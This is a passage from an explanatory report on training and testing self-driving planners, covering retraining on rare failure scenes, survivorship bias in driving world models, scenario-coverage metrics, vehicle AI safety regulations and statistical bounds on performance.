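The full method raised the success rate across 288 scenes from 73.7% to 88.9%. Each rate has a margin of error of four or five points, so a 15-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The car also made about as much progress as before, so it did not become safer simply by driving less.

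One planner trained on synthetic replays, in which the scene is new but does not respond to what the planner does. It succeeded in 87.2% of scenes, almost as many as the full method, but its progress fell by nearly a third. A car that hangs back for four seconds will usually avoid a crash and so count as successful. The planner's score in ordinary scenes also fell.

After reinforcement learning on ordinary recordings, the planner instead made more progress but succeeded less often, though the four-point drop in success rate could be chance. Training on rare recordings raised its open-loop score in rare scenes by 12 points but left its success rate unchanged. The planner had learned to propose better paths for recorded situations, but this did not help once its own actions changed the situation.

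Most of the improvement in success came from varying the traffic. Without the traffic network, interactive training raised success by only four points but produced the most progress. Adding the network raised success by another 11 points and reduced progress by nine. Drivers who expect to be cut off tend to leave more room, and the closed-loop score rose despite the extra caution. However, that score measures almost the same things that the training rewarded, so it favours every planner in the table trained by reinforcement learning over the two that were not.

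The researchers chose test scenes where planners were likely to fail, and these make up only 2.4% of the standard test set. As with the levels that Rutherford and colleagues selected, some of these scenes may have looked difficult only through bad luck. That cannot explain most of the gain, because it would have benefited every retrained planner, and those trained on recordings alone hardly improved.

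### Is it worth ten times as much data?

The researchers also trained planners by imitation on between 12,000 and 103,000 scenes. In rare scenes, the benefit of more data soon began to level off. The planner that started with 50,000 scenes and then went through the full method did better than the one trained on 103,000, so retraining on failures helped more than doubling the recordings.

*World Engine* goes further and claims that matching the result with recordings alone would take about ten times as much data, though one of its graph captions says about 14 times. Both numbers come from extending a curve far beyond the largest training set, to between 500,000 and 700,000 scenes. When a curve is nearly flat, a small change in its slope greatly changes where it reaches a given height. Even the much shorter forecasts that Naumann and colleagues tested missed by wide margins, so the estimates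 are best read as meaning much more than twice as much data.

### From the benchmark to production cars

The same researchers applied the method to a driving system that Huawei supplies for more than a million cars. The original planner had trained on about 80,000 hours of driving from over 100 cities. They retrained it on a mix of a million generated clips and five million ordinary ones. They compared the two versions in Huawei's simulator, running on the computer that the cars use.

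| Simulated test | Number of cases | Failure | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare cut-ins | 643 | Collisions with the car cutting in | −45.5% |
| | | Dangerously short time to collision | −13.4% |
| Other rare encounters | 1,206 | Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists | −15.8% |
| | | Collisions at intersections | −24.1% |
| Ordinary driving | 10,986 | Collisions with moving objects | −13.2% |
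| | | Collisions with stationary objects | −20.0% |

Encouragingly, the planner improved even after so much training, and it also got better at ordinary driving. The 45.5% figure is the most striking but also the narrowest, because it covers one type of collision in one set of 643 cases. We also can't tell from a percentage how many collisions there were. A fall from 11 to 6 and a fall from 110 to 60 are both 45.5%, but the first could easily be chance.

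The road test adds very little evidence that retraining made the planner safer. The original and retrained versions each drove about 200 km in Shanghai, and a safety driver had to intervene once with the original and never with the retrained one. If the two were equally safe, a single intervention would have a 50% chance of happening with the original. Zero interventions in 200 km is also compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as one every 67 km. The intervention is still a useful example of how the original planner could fail, because it tried to accelerate when a car began to merge into the lane. The retrained planner slowed down early in a similar encounter.

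The method also has limits that more testing would not remove. It can only find kinds of failure that occur somewhere in the recordings. The rendered images get worse as the car moves away from the original path, and the traffic network handles pedestrians and cyclists worse than cars. Repeating the whole cycle to find new failures made the small nuPlan planner unstable, and it is unknown whether a larger one would stay stable.

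### Generating scenes with a world model

Gaussian splatting can only redraw what the cameras recorded. A world model can fill in the rest, because it learns from large amounts of video how scenes look and change. It takes a starting image and the car's actions and generates the frames that might follow.

Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, announced such a model in February 2026. It is based on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further on driving and taught it to produce both camera images and readings from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. Engineers can control the car's actions and the layout of the road and its traffic, and they can change the weather or the entire scene with written instructions. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what the sensors on a Waymo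 car would have recorded.

The published examples include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, a broken-down lorry facing the wrong way and an elephant. Waymo's fleet could drive for a very long time without meeting any of these. The company also says the model stays realistic when the simulated car takes a completely different route from the recorded one, where splatting fails.

The only evidence for this is demonstrations. The announcement includes no figures for how closely the generated lidar readings match real ones, how often generated road users behave as real ones would, or whether Waymo's cars drive better after practising in these scenes. The elephant video shows that the model can put a believable elephant in a street, but not that it can simulate how an elephant would react to an approaching robotaxi, and there are hardly any recordings to check such a simulation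 against.

### Collisions that never happen

Crashes are easier to check because dashcams have recorded thousands of them. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) uses such videos to test whether world models can predict an imminent collision.

The researchers chose 100 videos in which the car with the camera crashed. They gave each model a single frame from shortly before the crash and the path the car actually took, and had it generate the video that followed. People then judged whether each generated video showed a collision, without knowing which model had produced it. Half a second before impact, a car travelling at 50 km/h is only seven metres from the point of collision, so the outcome should be fairly clear. But Vista, a widely used driving world model, generated a collision in only 9 of the 100 cases, and GEM, another driving world model, did so in 12.

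In the other cases, the models avoided the collision. Most often, the car with the camera slowed down or turned away even though its path was fixed in advance, or the gap between the vehicles stopped closing. Sometimes the other vehicle swerved, accelerated or vanished. In one example from Vista, a van crosses in front of the car and fades away.

The researchers call this survivorship bias. The usual driving datasets contain dangerous moments, but almost all of them ended safely. A model that fits these recordings perfectly will therefore predict a safe ending whenever two vehicles come too close. More recordings of the same kind would not correct this, just as more CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place did not teach controllers to look for the coin.

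Yang, Chitta and colleagues pointed out in *ReSim* (2025) that models trained on expert driving wrongly predict safe outcomes. They trained a model on roughly four million clips of real driving and about 88,000 clips from the CARLA simulator, some of which showed a car with random steering and speed. The model could show a car leaving the road when its given path led there. It also followed normal human paths more accurately than a version trained without the simulated clips.

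*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* uses real accidents instead. Its model trained on 7,700 ordinary clips from nuScenes and 7,939 clips from a collection of accident videos, of which 6,194 showed a crash. The researchers also gave extra weight in training to errors in the areas around other road users. Normally every part of the image counts equally, so a model can do well by getting the road and buildings right even if a small but important pedestrian moves wrongly. Half a second before impact, the new model generated a collision in 86 of the 100 cases.

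Part of this advantage may come from familiarity, since the accident clips in training and testing came from the same collection. But the model usually did not add crashes to uneventful footage from that collection. It generated a collision in 8% of 50 such clips, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM, and no model exceeded 1% in ordinary nuScenes clips. These uneventful clips came from well before the crash in each accident video, so a model could distinguish them from the accident clips largely by how close the nearest vehicle was. A more demanding test would use near misses, in which vehicles come just as close but do not touch.

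The researchers call their model neutral, but about 41% of its training samples ended in a crash, far more than in real driving. Even a low rate of false collisions matters when real ones are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 situations really led to a collision, the model would correctly generate 86 of them, but with a false-collision rate of 1% it would also generate about 1,000 that should not happen.

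### What the bias does to decisions

A world model that leaves out collisions will make dangerous actions look safe. To test this, the researchers used Vista and their own model to choose between two possible paths. Each model generated a video for both paths, and the same formula scored the results. In 200 difficult NAVSIM scenes where only one path was good, the paths chosen with Vista scored 0.637 on average, and those chosen with the researchers' model scored 0.783. Perfect choices would have scored 0.959.

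They also pulled a pedestrian dummy across the path of a real, human-driven van. In each of six trials, both models had to choose between driving on and braking at five moments before the dummy started to cross and five during the crossing. Vista chose correctly every time before the crossing but only 30% of the time during it, when its errors were failures to brake. The new model was right 90% of the time before the crossing, braking slightly too early in three cases, and was always right during it. The trials were few and the van was slow, but the two models clearly made opposite errors.

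The model takes about 23 seconds to generate a 25-frame clip, which is far too slow to guide a moving car, but it could still produce training scenes, where speed matters less. A controller trained inside a model like Vista could learn that driving at pedestrians is safe, because they tend to disappear. A controller trained inside the new model might sometimes be penalised for driving well and become too timid, which is a less serious problem.

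World Engine avoids the crudest form of this bias, in which a van vanishes instead of crashing, because it calculates collisions from the vehicles' positions. But its traffic network also learned from safe recordings, and the program nudges overlapping vehicles apart to make the traffic more realistic. Other drivers in its scenes may therefore get out of the way more readily than real ones would.

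### Learning to see a rare truck

Generated scenes can also help a car recognise unusual objects. In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked at trucks that carry large trees. From behind, the branches hide almost the entire truck, so it looks more like a hedge than a vehicle. Hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings contained fewer than five clips of such trucks.

At first, their world model could not reliably generate trucks carrying trees, so the researchers trained a small add-on to the model using equal shares of the rare clips and ordinary driving. They left the rest of the model unchanged so that it could still generate normal traffic. They then generated 500 ten-second clips of tree-carrying trucks in different places and conditions, and added them to 50,000 real clips to train an object detector.

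| Training data for the detector | Tree-carrying trucks found | Average precision on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real clips | 1.0% | 66.7% |
| The same, plus 500 generated clips | 69.7% | 66.8% |

The generated clips made up only 1% of the training data, and the detector still found ordinary objects just as well. The improvement is too large to be a statistical accident, but it is based on only 99 labelled examples. If so few recordings of these trucks exist, the examples probably show only a handful of different trucks from many angles and distances, and some may be the same trucks that the world model learned to generate. The result is therefore stronger evidence about these particular trucks than about tree-carrying trucks in general.

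Cheng and colleagues tested only whether the detector found the truck. They leave to future work how a controller drives when it meets a truck in a generated scene.

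## How is the coverage of a scenario set measured, and what do safety rules require?

Cheng and colleagues could add tree-carrying trucks to their training data because they already knew it contained almost none. To find gaps that nobody has noticed, engineers need a description of everything the car should handle and a way to measure how much of it their scenarios include. Coverage is the share of a defined space of scenarios that a scenario set represents.

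### Describing the space

The description starts with the operational design domain, the stated set of conditions in which the developers intend a system to work. For a delivery van, it might be streets in one city with a speed limit of up to 50 km/h, in daylight and without snow. The van can still meet conditions outside this domain, such as snow that starts halfway through a delivery. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, distinguish the stated domain from the conditions a vehicle actually meets, and leave it to future research to measure how well one covers the other.

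The six-layer model from PEGASUS, a German research project on testing automated cars, is one way to describe scenarios in detail. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) calls the model particularly relevant to measuring coverage because it helps divide an endless range of situations into manageable parts.

| Layer | Example for the van |
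|---|---|
| Road layout and surface | A narrow cobbled street |
| Fixed structures and signs | A give-way sign |
| Temporary changes | Roadworks that close one lane |
| Moving objects | A cyclist coming the other way |
| Weather and light | Light rain at dusk |
| Digital information | An out-of-date map |

A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as "a car moves into the van's lane just ahead of it". Engineers turn this into a logical scenario by giving ranges: the van drives at 30 to 50 km/h, the gap is 5 to 30 metres, and the other car is up to 20 km/h slower. They then pick one value from each range to get a concrete scenario, such as a van driving at 43 km/h, a gap of 12 metres, and a car that is 15 km/h slower.

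Each logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones, so any set of tests covers practically 0% of them. A useful measure therefore has to count something finite. De Gelder and colleagues, following earlier work by Rob Alexander and colleagues, say that the measure should be a percentage and that 100% should be achievable in practice. The number of kilometres driven meets neither condition.

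### Counting labels

De Gelder and colleagues sort scenarios into categories, such as "cut-in", and give each one tags, such as "truck nearby". Every combination of a tag and a category is a cell that should contain at least n scenarios. If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, then

coverage = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

They tried this on HighD, a set of drone recordings of over 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. The 10 categories and 18 tags give 180 cells, each with at least 10 scenarios, so coverage is 100% for n = 10. For n = 100, their counts give 96.6%, although the emptiest cell has only 12 scenarios.

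The percentage also depends on what the list includes. None of the 180 cells stands for rain, darkness, a pedestrian or a junction, so a data set without any of them could still score 100%.

Another of their measures is the share of recorded time that falls into at least one category. It was about 75%, because for the rest of the time no other vehicle was doing anything on the list. Adding the category "no vehicle ahead" would raise it to 100%. A single category called "driving on a motorway" would also give 100%, but the researchers point out that it could miss important information. A developer can therefore raise coverage by making the categories vaguer.

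Someone also has to label the recordings. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses 95 types of conflict from a large American study of human drivers. People label a small number of ten-second clips, and a vision-language model learns from them to label many more. A much smaller network then learns to predict the same labels from signals that the car's perception system has already computed, so running it on a whole fleet's recordings takes little computation. The small network can learn the vision-language model's mistakes. The conflict types also come from human driving, so they may not include problems specific to automated cars.

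### Why a few tests can contain every pair

Suppose the van's engineers describe each scenario by ten factors, such as road type, weather and the gap to the car ahead, and allow four values for each. That gives 1,048,576 (4¹⁰) full combinations, far too many to test on a track.

Combinatorial coverage counts smaller groups of values instead:

t-way coverage = combinations of t values that occur in the set / all possible combinations of t values

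Ten factors with four values each form 45 pairs of factors (t = 2). Each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which gives 720 combinations in total. For triples (t = 3), there are 120 groups of factors with 64 combinations each, or 7,680 in total. Engineers leave out impossible combinations, such as heavy snow at 30°C.

Each test sets all ten factors, so it contains 45 pairs. Sixteen tests would be enough if no pair occurred twice, but with ten factors some repetition is unavoidable.

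A short argument shows that 102 tests are always enough. A test with random values has a one in 16 chance of containing any particular pair, so on average it picks up a sixteenth of the pairs still missing. At least one possible test must do as well as the average. If the engineers choose such a test each time, the number of missing pairs after N tests is at most

720 × (15/16)^N

which falls below 1 when N reaches 102. Search programs do better than this and typically need about 30 tests. The number also grows slowly as the description becomes more detailed. With 20 factors there are about a trillion full combinations, but the same argument gives a limit of only 125 tests. For triples of ten factors, it gives 569.

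A set that covers every pair can still miss most triples. Thirty tests contain at most 30 × 120 = 3,600 triples, less than half of the 7,680 possible. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) notes that accidents involve multiple conditions and cites a camera that failed to recognise a white truck. If a failure occurs only when the truck is white, the sky is bright and the truck is crossing the road, the 30 tests may include each pair of these conditions but never all three together.

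Dividing each factor into four values also hides differences within each value. If one value for the gap is "5 to 10 metres", a test at 9 metres counts as covering that whole range, though the van might crash at 6 metres.

### Weighting by frequency and measuring distance

Combinatorial coverage treats a rare combination like a common one. The alternative is to weight each combination by its share of real driving:

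weighted coverage = total share of driving made up by the combinations in the set

If a scenario set includes three of four kinds of weather, all but snow, its plain coverage is 75%. If snow makes up 1% of driving, the set's weighted coverage is 99%. The weighted figure better reflects an average day, but a fleet that drives 100 million kilometres a year would drive a million of them in snow, which the set doesn't cover.

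Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2022) extended combinatorial coverage to record how often each combination occurs in a set, not just whether it occurs. The frequency matters for training because a network may learn almost nothing from a single example. To calculate the weighted figure above, engineers would also need each combination's frequency on the road.

Evening out the frequencies does not always improve a model's performance. The pilot study *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that uneven frequencies could raise or lower performance, and that adding more data did not necessarily remove the effect.

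Engineers can also measure coverage without choosing values for each factor. They can place scenarios in a learned space where similar ones lie close together, as Xing and colleagues did with robot images, then calculate the share of scenarios the system meets in use that lie within a distance r of a training scenario.

Mühlenstädt and Bause built such a space for traffic. They represent each moment as a graph whose points are road users and whose links show who is following whom, who is in a neighbouring lane and who is coming the other way. For example, two cars in one lane and a third in the next become three points and two links. The program searches for oncoming vehicles up to 100 metres ahead but only 10 metres behind, because a car that has already passed hardly matters. It also drops links that other links already imply. They then train a network to place similar graphs close together.

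The researchers tried this on recorded traffic from Argoverse 2.0 and simulated traffic from CARLA. They report that the resulting space has a meaningful structure, suitable for grouping scenes and spotting unusual ones. This does not show that a controller drives worse in scenes far from its training data. The graph also leaves out whether the road is wet unless someone adds it. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of the field, likewise says that the coverage grouping methods give is only as complete as the features that go into them.

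Distance can also help engineers choose what to add. Xu and colleagues combine it with two other quantities in a score for each scenario:

value = w₁ × risk + w₂ × the controller's uncertainty + w₃ × distance from the training set

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each quantity contributes to the score. An elephant in a car park is far from the training set but may pose little risk, while a common type of junction can still score highly if the controller's uncertainty there is high.

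### Does higher coverage lead to better performance?

Few studies have tested this directly, and the two with the clearest numbers are about a simulated robot arm and handwritten digits.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, told a robot arm to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons. That makes 64 tasks and 48 pairs of values. Sixteen tasks are enough to contain every pair exactly once. One way to choose them is to fill a grid so that each button number appears once in every row and column:

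| | Container 1 | Container 2 | Container 3 | Container 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Object 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Object 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Object 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A controller trained on 16 tasks of this kind succeeded in 78.2% of trials on the other 48, compared with 78.6% for one trained on all 64 tasks with the same total number of demonstrations. When demonstrations were scarce, training on the 16 tasks gave better results than spreading the demonstrations over all 64.

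The researchers also varied the number of training tasks, always including each object, container and button at least once. Prediction error is how far the controller's output was from the demonstrations.

| Training tasks | Prediction error, trained tasks | Prediction error, new tasks | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0065 | 0.0342 | 1% |
| 8 | 0.0066 | 0.0155 | 24% |
| 16 | 0.0067 | 0.0076 | 82% |

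The controller trained on four tasks failed at almost every new task, even though it had seen every object, container and button in training. The error on trained tasks hardly changed, so measuring it would not have revealed this failure.

This table alone cannot separate the effect of pair coverage from that of the number of training tasks, because both rise together. The best evidence that pair coverage itself helps is that, among controllers with the same number of training tasks, success was generally higher on new tasks that had more of their pairs in training.

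The sparsely trained controllers failed in large part because they had not learned to connect instructions with skills they already had. A controller trained on only four tasks succeeded in 0.4% of trials on the other 60, but in 54.7% after further training with a single demonstration of each of the 64 tasks. One demonstration is very little to learn a movement from, so the controller had probably learned most of the movements already.

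Some pairs matter more than others. In another task, the robot had to put two objects into different containers, but the instruction named only the container for the second object, so the right place for the first depended on it. With the number of training tasks fixed at 12, success on new tasks rose as the training set included more of the pairs that linked the first object's place to the second object's container. Engineers who know about such a link can make sure the training set covers it. Wang and colleagues add that longer tasks may need coverage of triples or larger groups.

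In all these experiments, the researchers knew every factor that varied in the instructions. Nobody has such a list for a city street.

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how much ink it contains, and its position in a space that another network had learned from the images. They then used a measure from Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*:

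missing share = pairs that occur in the test set but not in training / all pairs in the test set

The last two columns show accuracy on images whose pairs all occurred in training and on images with at least one new pair.

| Rotation | Missing share | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, familiar pairs | Accuracy, a new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 7% | 95% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 5% | 75% | 76% | 51% |
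| 45° | 10% | 44% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 7% | 27% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 7% | 20% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 9% | 17% | 21% | 9% |

At every angle, the network did much worse on images with a new pair. Coverage can therefore help testers pick out difficult cases, though some digits may simply be harder to recognise when rotated.

The missing share stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%, so it was a poor guide to the network's overall accuracy. Even on images with only familiar pairs, accuracy at 90° was just 21%. Cody and colleagues report that coverage does follow accuracy, but they use the reverse measure, the share of pairs in the upright images that never occur in the rotated ones. That share rises from 4% to 28%, but it measures how much of the training data is missing from the test, not how much of the test is new. The link also disappeared when they left out position,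 the only factor that depends much on rotation.

They also compared a network trained on 9,000 images rotated by 15° with one trained on 12,000 images rotated by 0°, 15° or 30°. Both were tested on 30,000 images rotated by 30°, 45° or 60°. With the more varied training set, the number of test images with a new pair fell from 1,337 to 232, and overall accuracy rose from about 73% to 85%. However, most of this gain came from images whose pairs were familiar to both networks, and the more varied set included one of the test angles, 30°. Coverage and accuracy improved together, but the experiment does not show that one caused the other.

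Cody and colleagues present their results as refuting a 2019 study by Li and colleagues, which found no link between a network's errors and test coverage of its internal units. The two studies can both be right because they measured different things.

Evidence from driving is weaker. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) tested a system that estimates how far the road ahead is clear. Its estimates were within two metres of the true distance in about half of the groups of scenes that were rare among the 30,944 training scenes, and in nine in ten of the groups of common scenes. This is consistent with the system needing more examples of rare scenes, but those scenes may also be harder for other reasons.

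*OnCue* (2026), which generates dangerous situations with hidden road users, tested the effect of removing pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle scenarios from training, one kind at a time. The paper reports that removing examples also shortened the training, so the loss in performance cannot be attributed to coverage alone. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem in their lane-change experiment by keeping the training set the same size, but they measured only how closely the controller followed human paths.

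### Coverage of training data and coverage of tests

The same coverage percentage can mean very different things for training and test scenarios, because the training set should give a controller enough examples to learn from, while testing should measure how often it fails.

In a set of 30 tests that contains all 720 pairs, each pair appears about twice. If the van failed in 78% of scenarios that combine rain with roadworks, it would still have a 5% chance of passing both tests of that pair. To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate in such scenarios is below 1%, it would have to pass about 300 independent tests in a row. Full pair coverage can therefore reveal a combination in which the van nearly always fails, but is unlikely to reveal one in which it fails once in 50 times.

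Ordinary software is easier to test in this respect, because a fault that depends on two settings usually appears whenever they occur together. Aviation has also long measured how thoroughly tests exercise program code. For life-critical software, tests must show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this criterion does not fit neural networks. A network's behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers, and its code performs much the same calculations whether the camera shows an empty road or a child.

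Testers should also know which test scenarios resemble the training data. If the van trained on rain and on roadworks but never on both together, a test that combines them measures whether its skills carry over. If it trained on hundreds of wet roadworks, the same test measures how well it learned them. Reporting results for familiar and new scenarios separately, as Cody and colleagues did, is more informative than one average.

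### What the rules for cars require

The main texts differ in their legal force.

| Text | Main demand | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Reduce the risk from known and unknown unsafe scenarios | Voluntary |
| ISO 34502 | Derive tests from foreseeable dangers | Voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Manage data as part of the safety work | Voluntary |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Prove safety to an approval authority | Adopted, not yet in force |
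| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Similar demands for national laws | Adopted, needs national law to bind manufacturers |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Use relevant, representative and complete data | Law, but not directly for cars and aircraft |
| EASA's AI guidance | Show that data fit the operational design domain | Guidance and proposals |

ISO, the international standards organisation, publishes standards that companies follow by choice unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. ISO 21448, from 2022, deals with dangers that arise when nothing has broken. A camera may work exactly as its makers intended and still fail to see a traffic light against a low sun. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them:

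| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The van stops at a red light on a cloudy day | Low sun hides the traffic light |
| Unknown | An unusual junction that nobody tested but the van can handle | A picture of a green light on the back of a lorry |

Developers should fix known unsafe scenarios by improving the system or restricting where and when it operates. They should also search for unknown unsafe scenarios until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard does not specify what percentage of scenarios would be enough, so the manufacturer has to set and justify its own targets.

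Coverage measures help mainly with known scenarios, because they count only factors that someone has already listed. Researchers can estimate how many kinds of scenario remain unseen, and Waymo's recalls show that some are discovered only after the cars are in service.

ISO 34502, also from 2022, describes how to derive test scenarios. It groups dangers by their source: what the car perceives, what other traffic does, and how the vehicle responds to its controls. The aim is to avoid accidents that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Two companion standards provide a vocabulary for the operational design domain and matching tags for scenarios, which De Gelder and colleagues suggest using in their coverage measure.

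ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including the data used to train and test it. Under it, developers should state what a data set must contain, examine how gaps or errors in the data could cause danger, check that the data meets the requirements, and keep it up to date. For example, if a van must recognise children at dusk, its training and test data must include such scenes.

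On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted rules for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls them the first international regulation for such systems. There are two texts because countries approve cars in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale, as in Europe and Japan. It applies to cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

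The manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists the other main duties in that text: a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring after the vehicles are on sale. The law firm Sidley's analysis of the January draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), notes that the draft sets no single performance figure that every system must reach.

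De Gelder and colleagues explain that the UN's earlier framework for testing automated vehicles required test scenarios to cover the operational design domain adequately. The drafting documents for the new rules include a paper on using a vehicle's domain to identify scenarios and the skills the vehicle needs. A manufacturer could use any of the coverage measures described above in its safety case, but it would have to explain why its chosen factors and percentage are suitable.

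Regulation No. 185 is not yet binding, because governments have six months to object after the UN notifies them. Once in force, it will bind manufacturers that seek approval under it in countries that apply it. Governments that voted for the Global Technical Regulation must begin considering it for their own law, but they do not have to adopt it. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping and a 2022 EU regulation on certain uses of fully automated vehicles are already binding, but they are narrower. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the new texts in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but called them a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

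### The AI Act and aircraft

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the place and circumstances of use where this matters. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, Article 10 can apply directly to systems such as an AI safety component in a city's traffic control system.

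It does not apply directly to cars and aircraft covered by the EU's approval laws for those products, but the European Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. For aviation, much of this work falls to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. Its plan for new AI rules, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, responds to the part of the Act that contains Article 10 and builds on EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work with a person as a team.

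EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. In a 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA lists controls on how developers collect, select and label data, and on the quality and representativeness of the resulting data. Its guidance distinguishes completeness from representativeness. A data set is complete if it covers the whole operational design domain well enough, and representative if its main features occur in roughly the same proportions as they do when the system is in use.

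The requirements that a scenario set be complete and representative can conflict. Suppose a system helps pilots find the runway, and one landing in 1,000 takes place in fog. A representative set of 10,000 images contains about ten in fog, which may be too few to train or test the system. Adding 1,000 foggy images makes the set more complete but less representative. Engineers can use the larger set for training and for testing each condition, then weight the test results by how often each condition occurs to estimate average performance.

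The guidance is not binding, and EASA's first formal proposal, published in November 2025, was a consultation. The proposal covers supervised learning, which includes most imitation learning, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. EASA intends to add reinforcement learning later, so the proposal does not yet cover controllers like the one that flew the racing drone Swift. Unmanned Airspace, a drone traffic news site, reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

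## What can a scenario set guarantee about situations nobody foresaw?

Test scenarios can support a guarantee even about situations that nobody has listed, as long as those situations come from the same source as the tests. Suppose the engineers of a delivery van have finished training its controller. They test it on 1,000 scenarios drawn independently and at random from the streets where it will work, and it succeeds in 950. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far the true success rate is likely to be from the measured 95%:

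probability that the error is at least ε ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²)

Here N is the number of tests. If we set the right-hand side to 5% and solve for ε, we get

ε = √(ln 40 / (2N))

For N = 1,000 this is 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points, so with 95% confidence the van's true success rate is between 90.7% and 99.3%.

The formula does not depend on the number of possible situations. A city can produce situations that no engineer has imagined, but random draws include them about as often as they occur, so the measured rate already allows for them. Reducing the margin to one percentage point, however, takes about 18,400 tests. If failures are rare, a direct calculation gives a tighter limit. For example, a van that passes all 1,000 tests has a failure rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence.

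The tests must also be independent. If the 1,000 scenarios come from a few streets and provide only as much information as 100 independent ones, the margin grows to 13.6 points. And the controller must stay fixed. If the engineers correct it after studying the failures and rerun the same tests, those tests have become training scenarios.

### Guarantees from the training scenarios themselves

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to training scores, because training selects a controller for doing well on those same scenarios. If a million controllers each succeed half the time by luck, each has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing all 20 scenarios in a training set. The odds are then better than even that at least one has a perfect training score.

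If the engineers list all M candidates before they look at the scenarios, they can correct for this selection:

ε = √(ln(2M/0.05) / (2N))

With a million candidates and 1,000 scenarios, the margin is 9.4 points instead of 4.3. A neural network has far too many possible settings for such a list. Anirudha Majumdar, Alec Farid and Anoopkumar Sonar therefore used PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") in *PAC-Bayes Control*, first published in 2018. Before training, the engineers choose a probability distribution P₀ over controllers without looking at the training scenarios. Training turns it into another distribution, P, from which the robot draws its controller. With 95% confidence,

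failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in training + √((KL(P, P₀) + ln(2√N / 0.05)) / (2N))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Cornelisse and colleagues also used to keep their controller close to human driving. Here it measures how far the training scenarios have moved the choice of controller. With 1,000 scenarios, the added term is 6 points if KL is 0, 9 points if KL is 10 and 23 points if KL is 100. If KL is 1,000, the term is 71 points, which leaves almost no guarantee.

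Memorising many scenarios usually requires a large KL divergence from P₀, so the guarantee for a controller that memorises is weak. Majumdar and colleagues therefore trained controllers to minimise the whole right-hand side of the bound, in simulated obstacle avoidance and grasping. But large networks can end up far from P₀ even when they generalise well, so the bound may be much too pessimistic.

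Hoeffding's inequality and the PAC-Bayes bound both describe average performance over one scenario distribution, and they no longer apply when that distribution changes. Suppose the van succeeds in 99% of scenarios in the city where the engineers tested it. The city then opens a tram line, and 5% of scenarios now involve trams. The van's success rate stays at 99% if it handles trams as well as everything else, but falls to about 94% if it fails in every tram scenario. The engineers could not learn which to expect from even a million more tests run before the trams arrived. Mathematicians have derived bounds for distributions that change by a limited amount, but the engineers would have to specify that limit to use them.

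### Estimating what nobody has seen

Engineers can estimate how often their van will meet kinds of event that exist already but are missing from its records. Alan Turing devised the method during his wartime codebreaking, and I. J. Good published it in 1953:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / events recorded

If a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events, and 300 kinds of event appear in the log exactly once, the chance that the next unusual event is of a new kind is about 3%.

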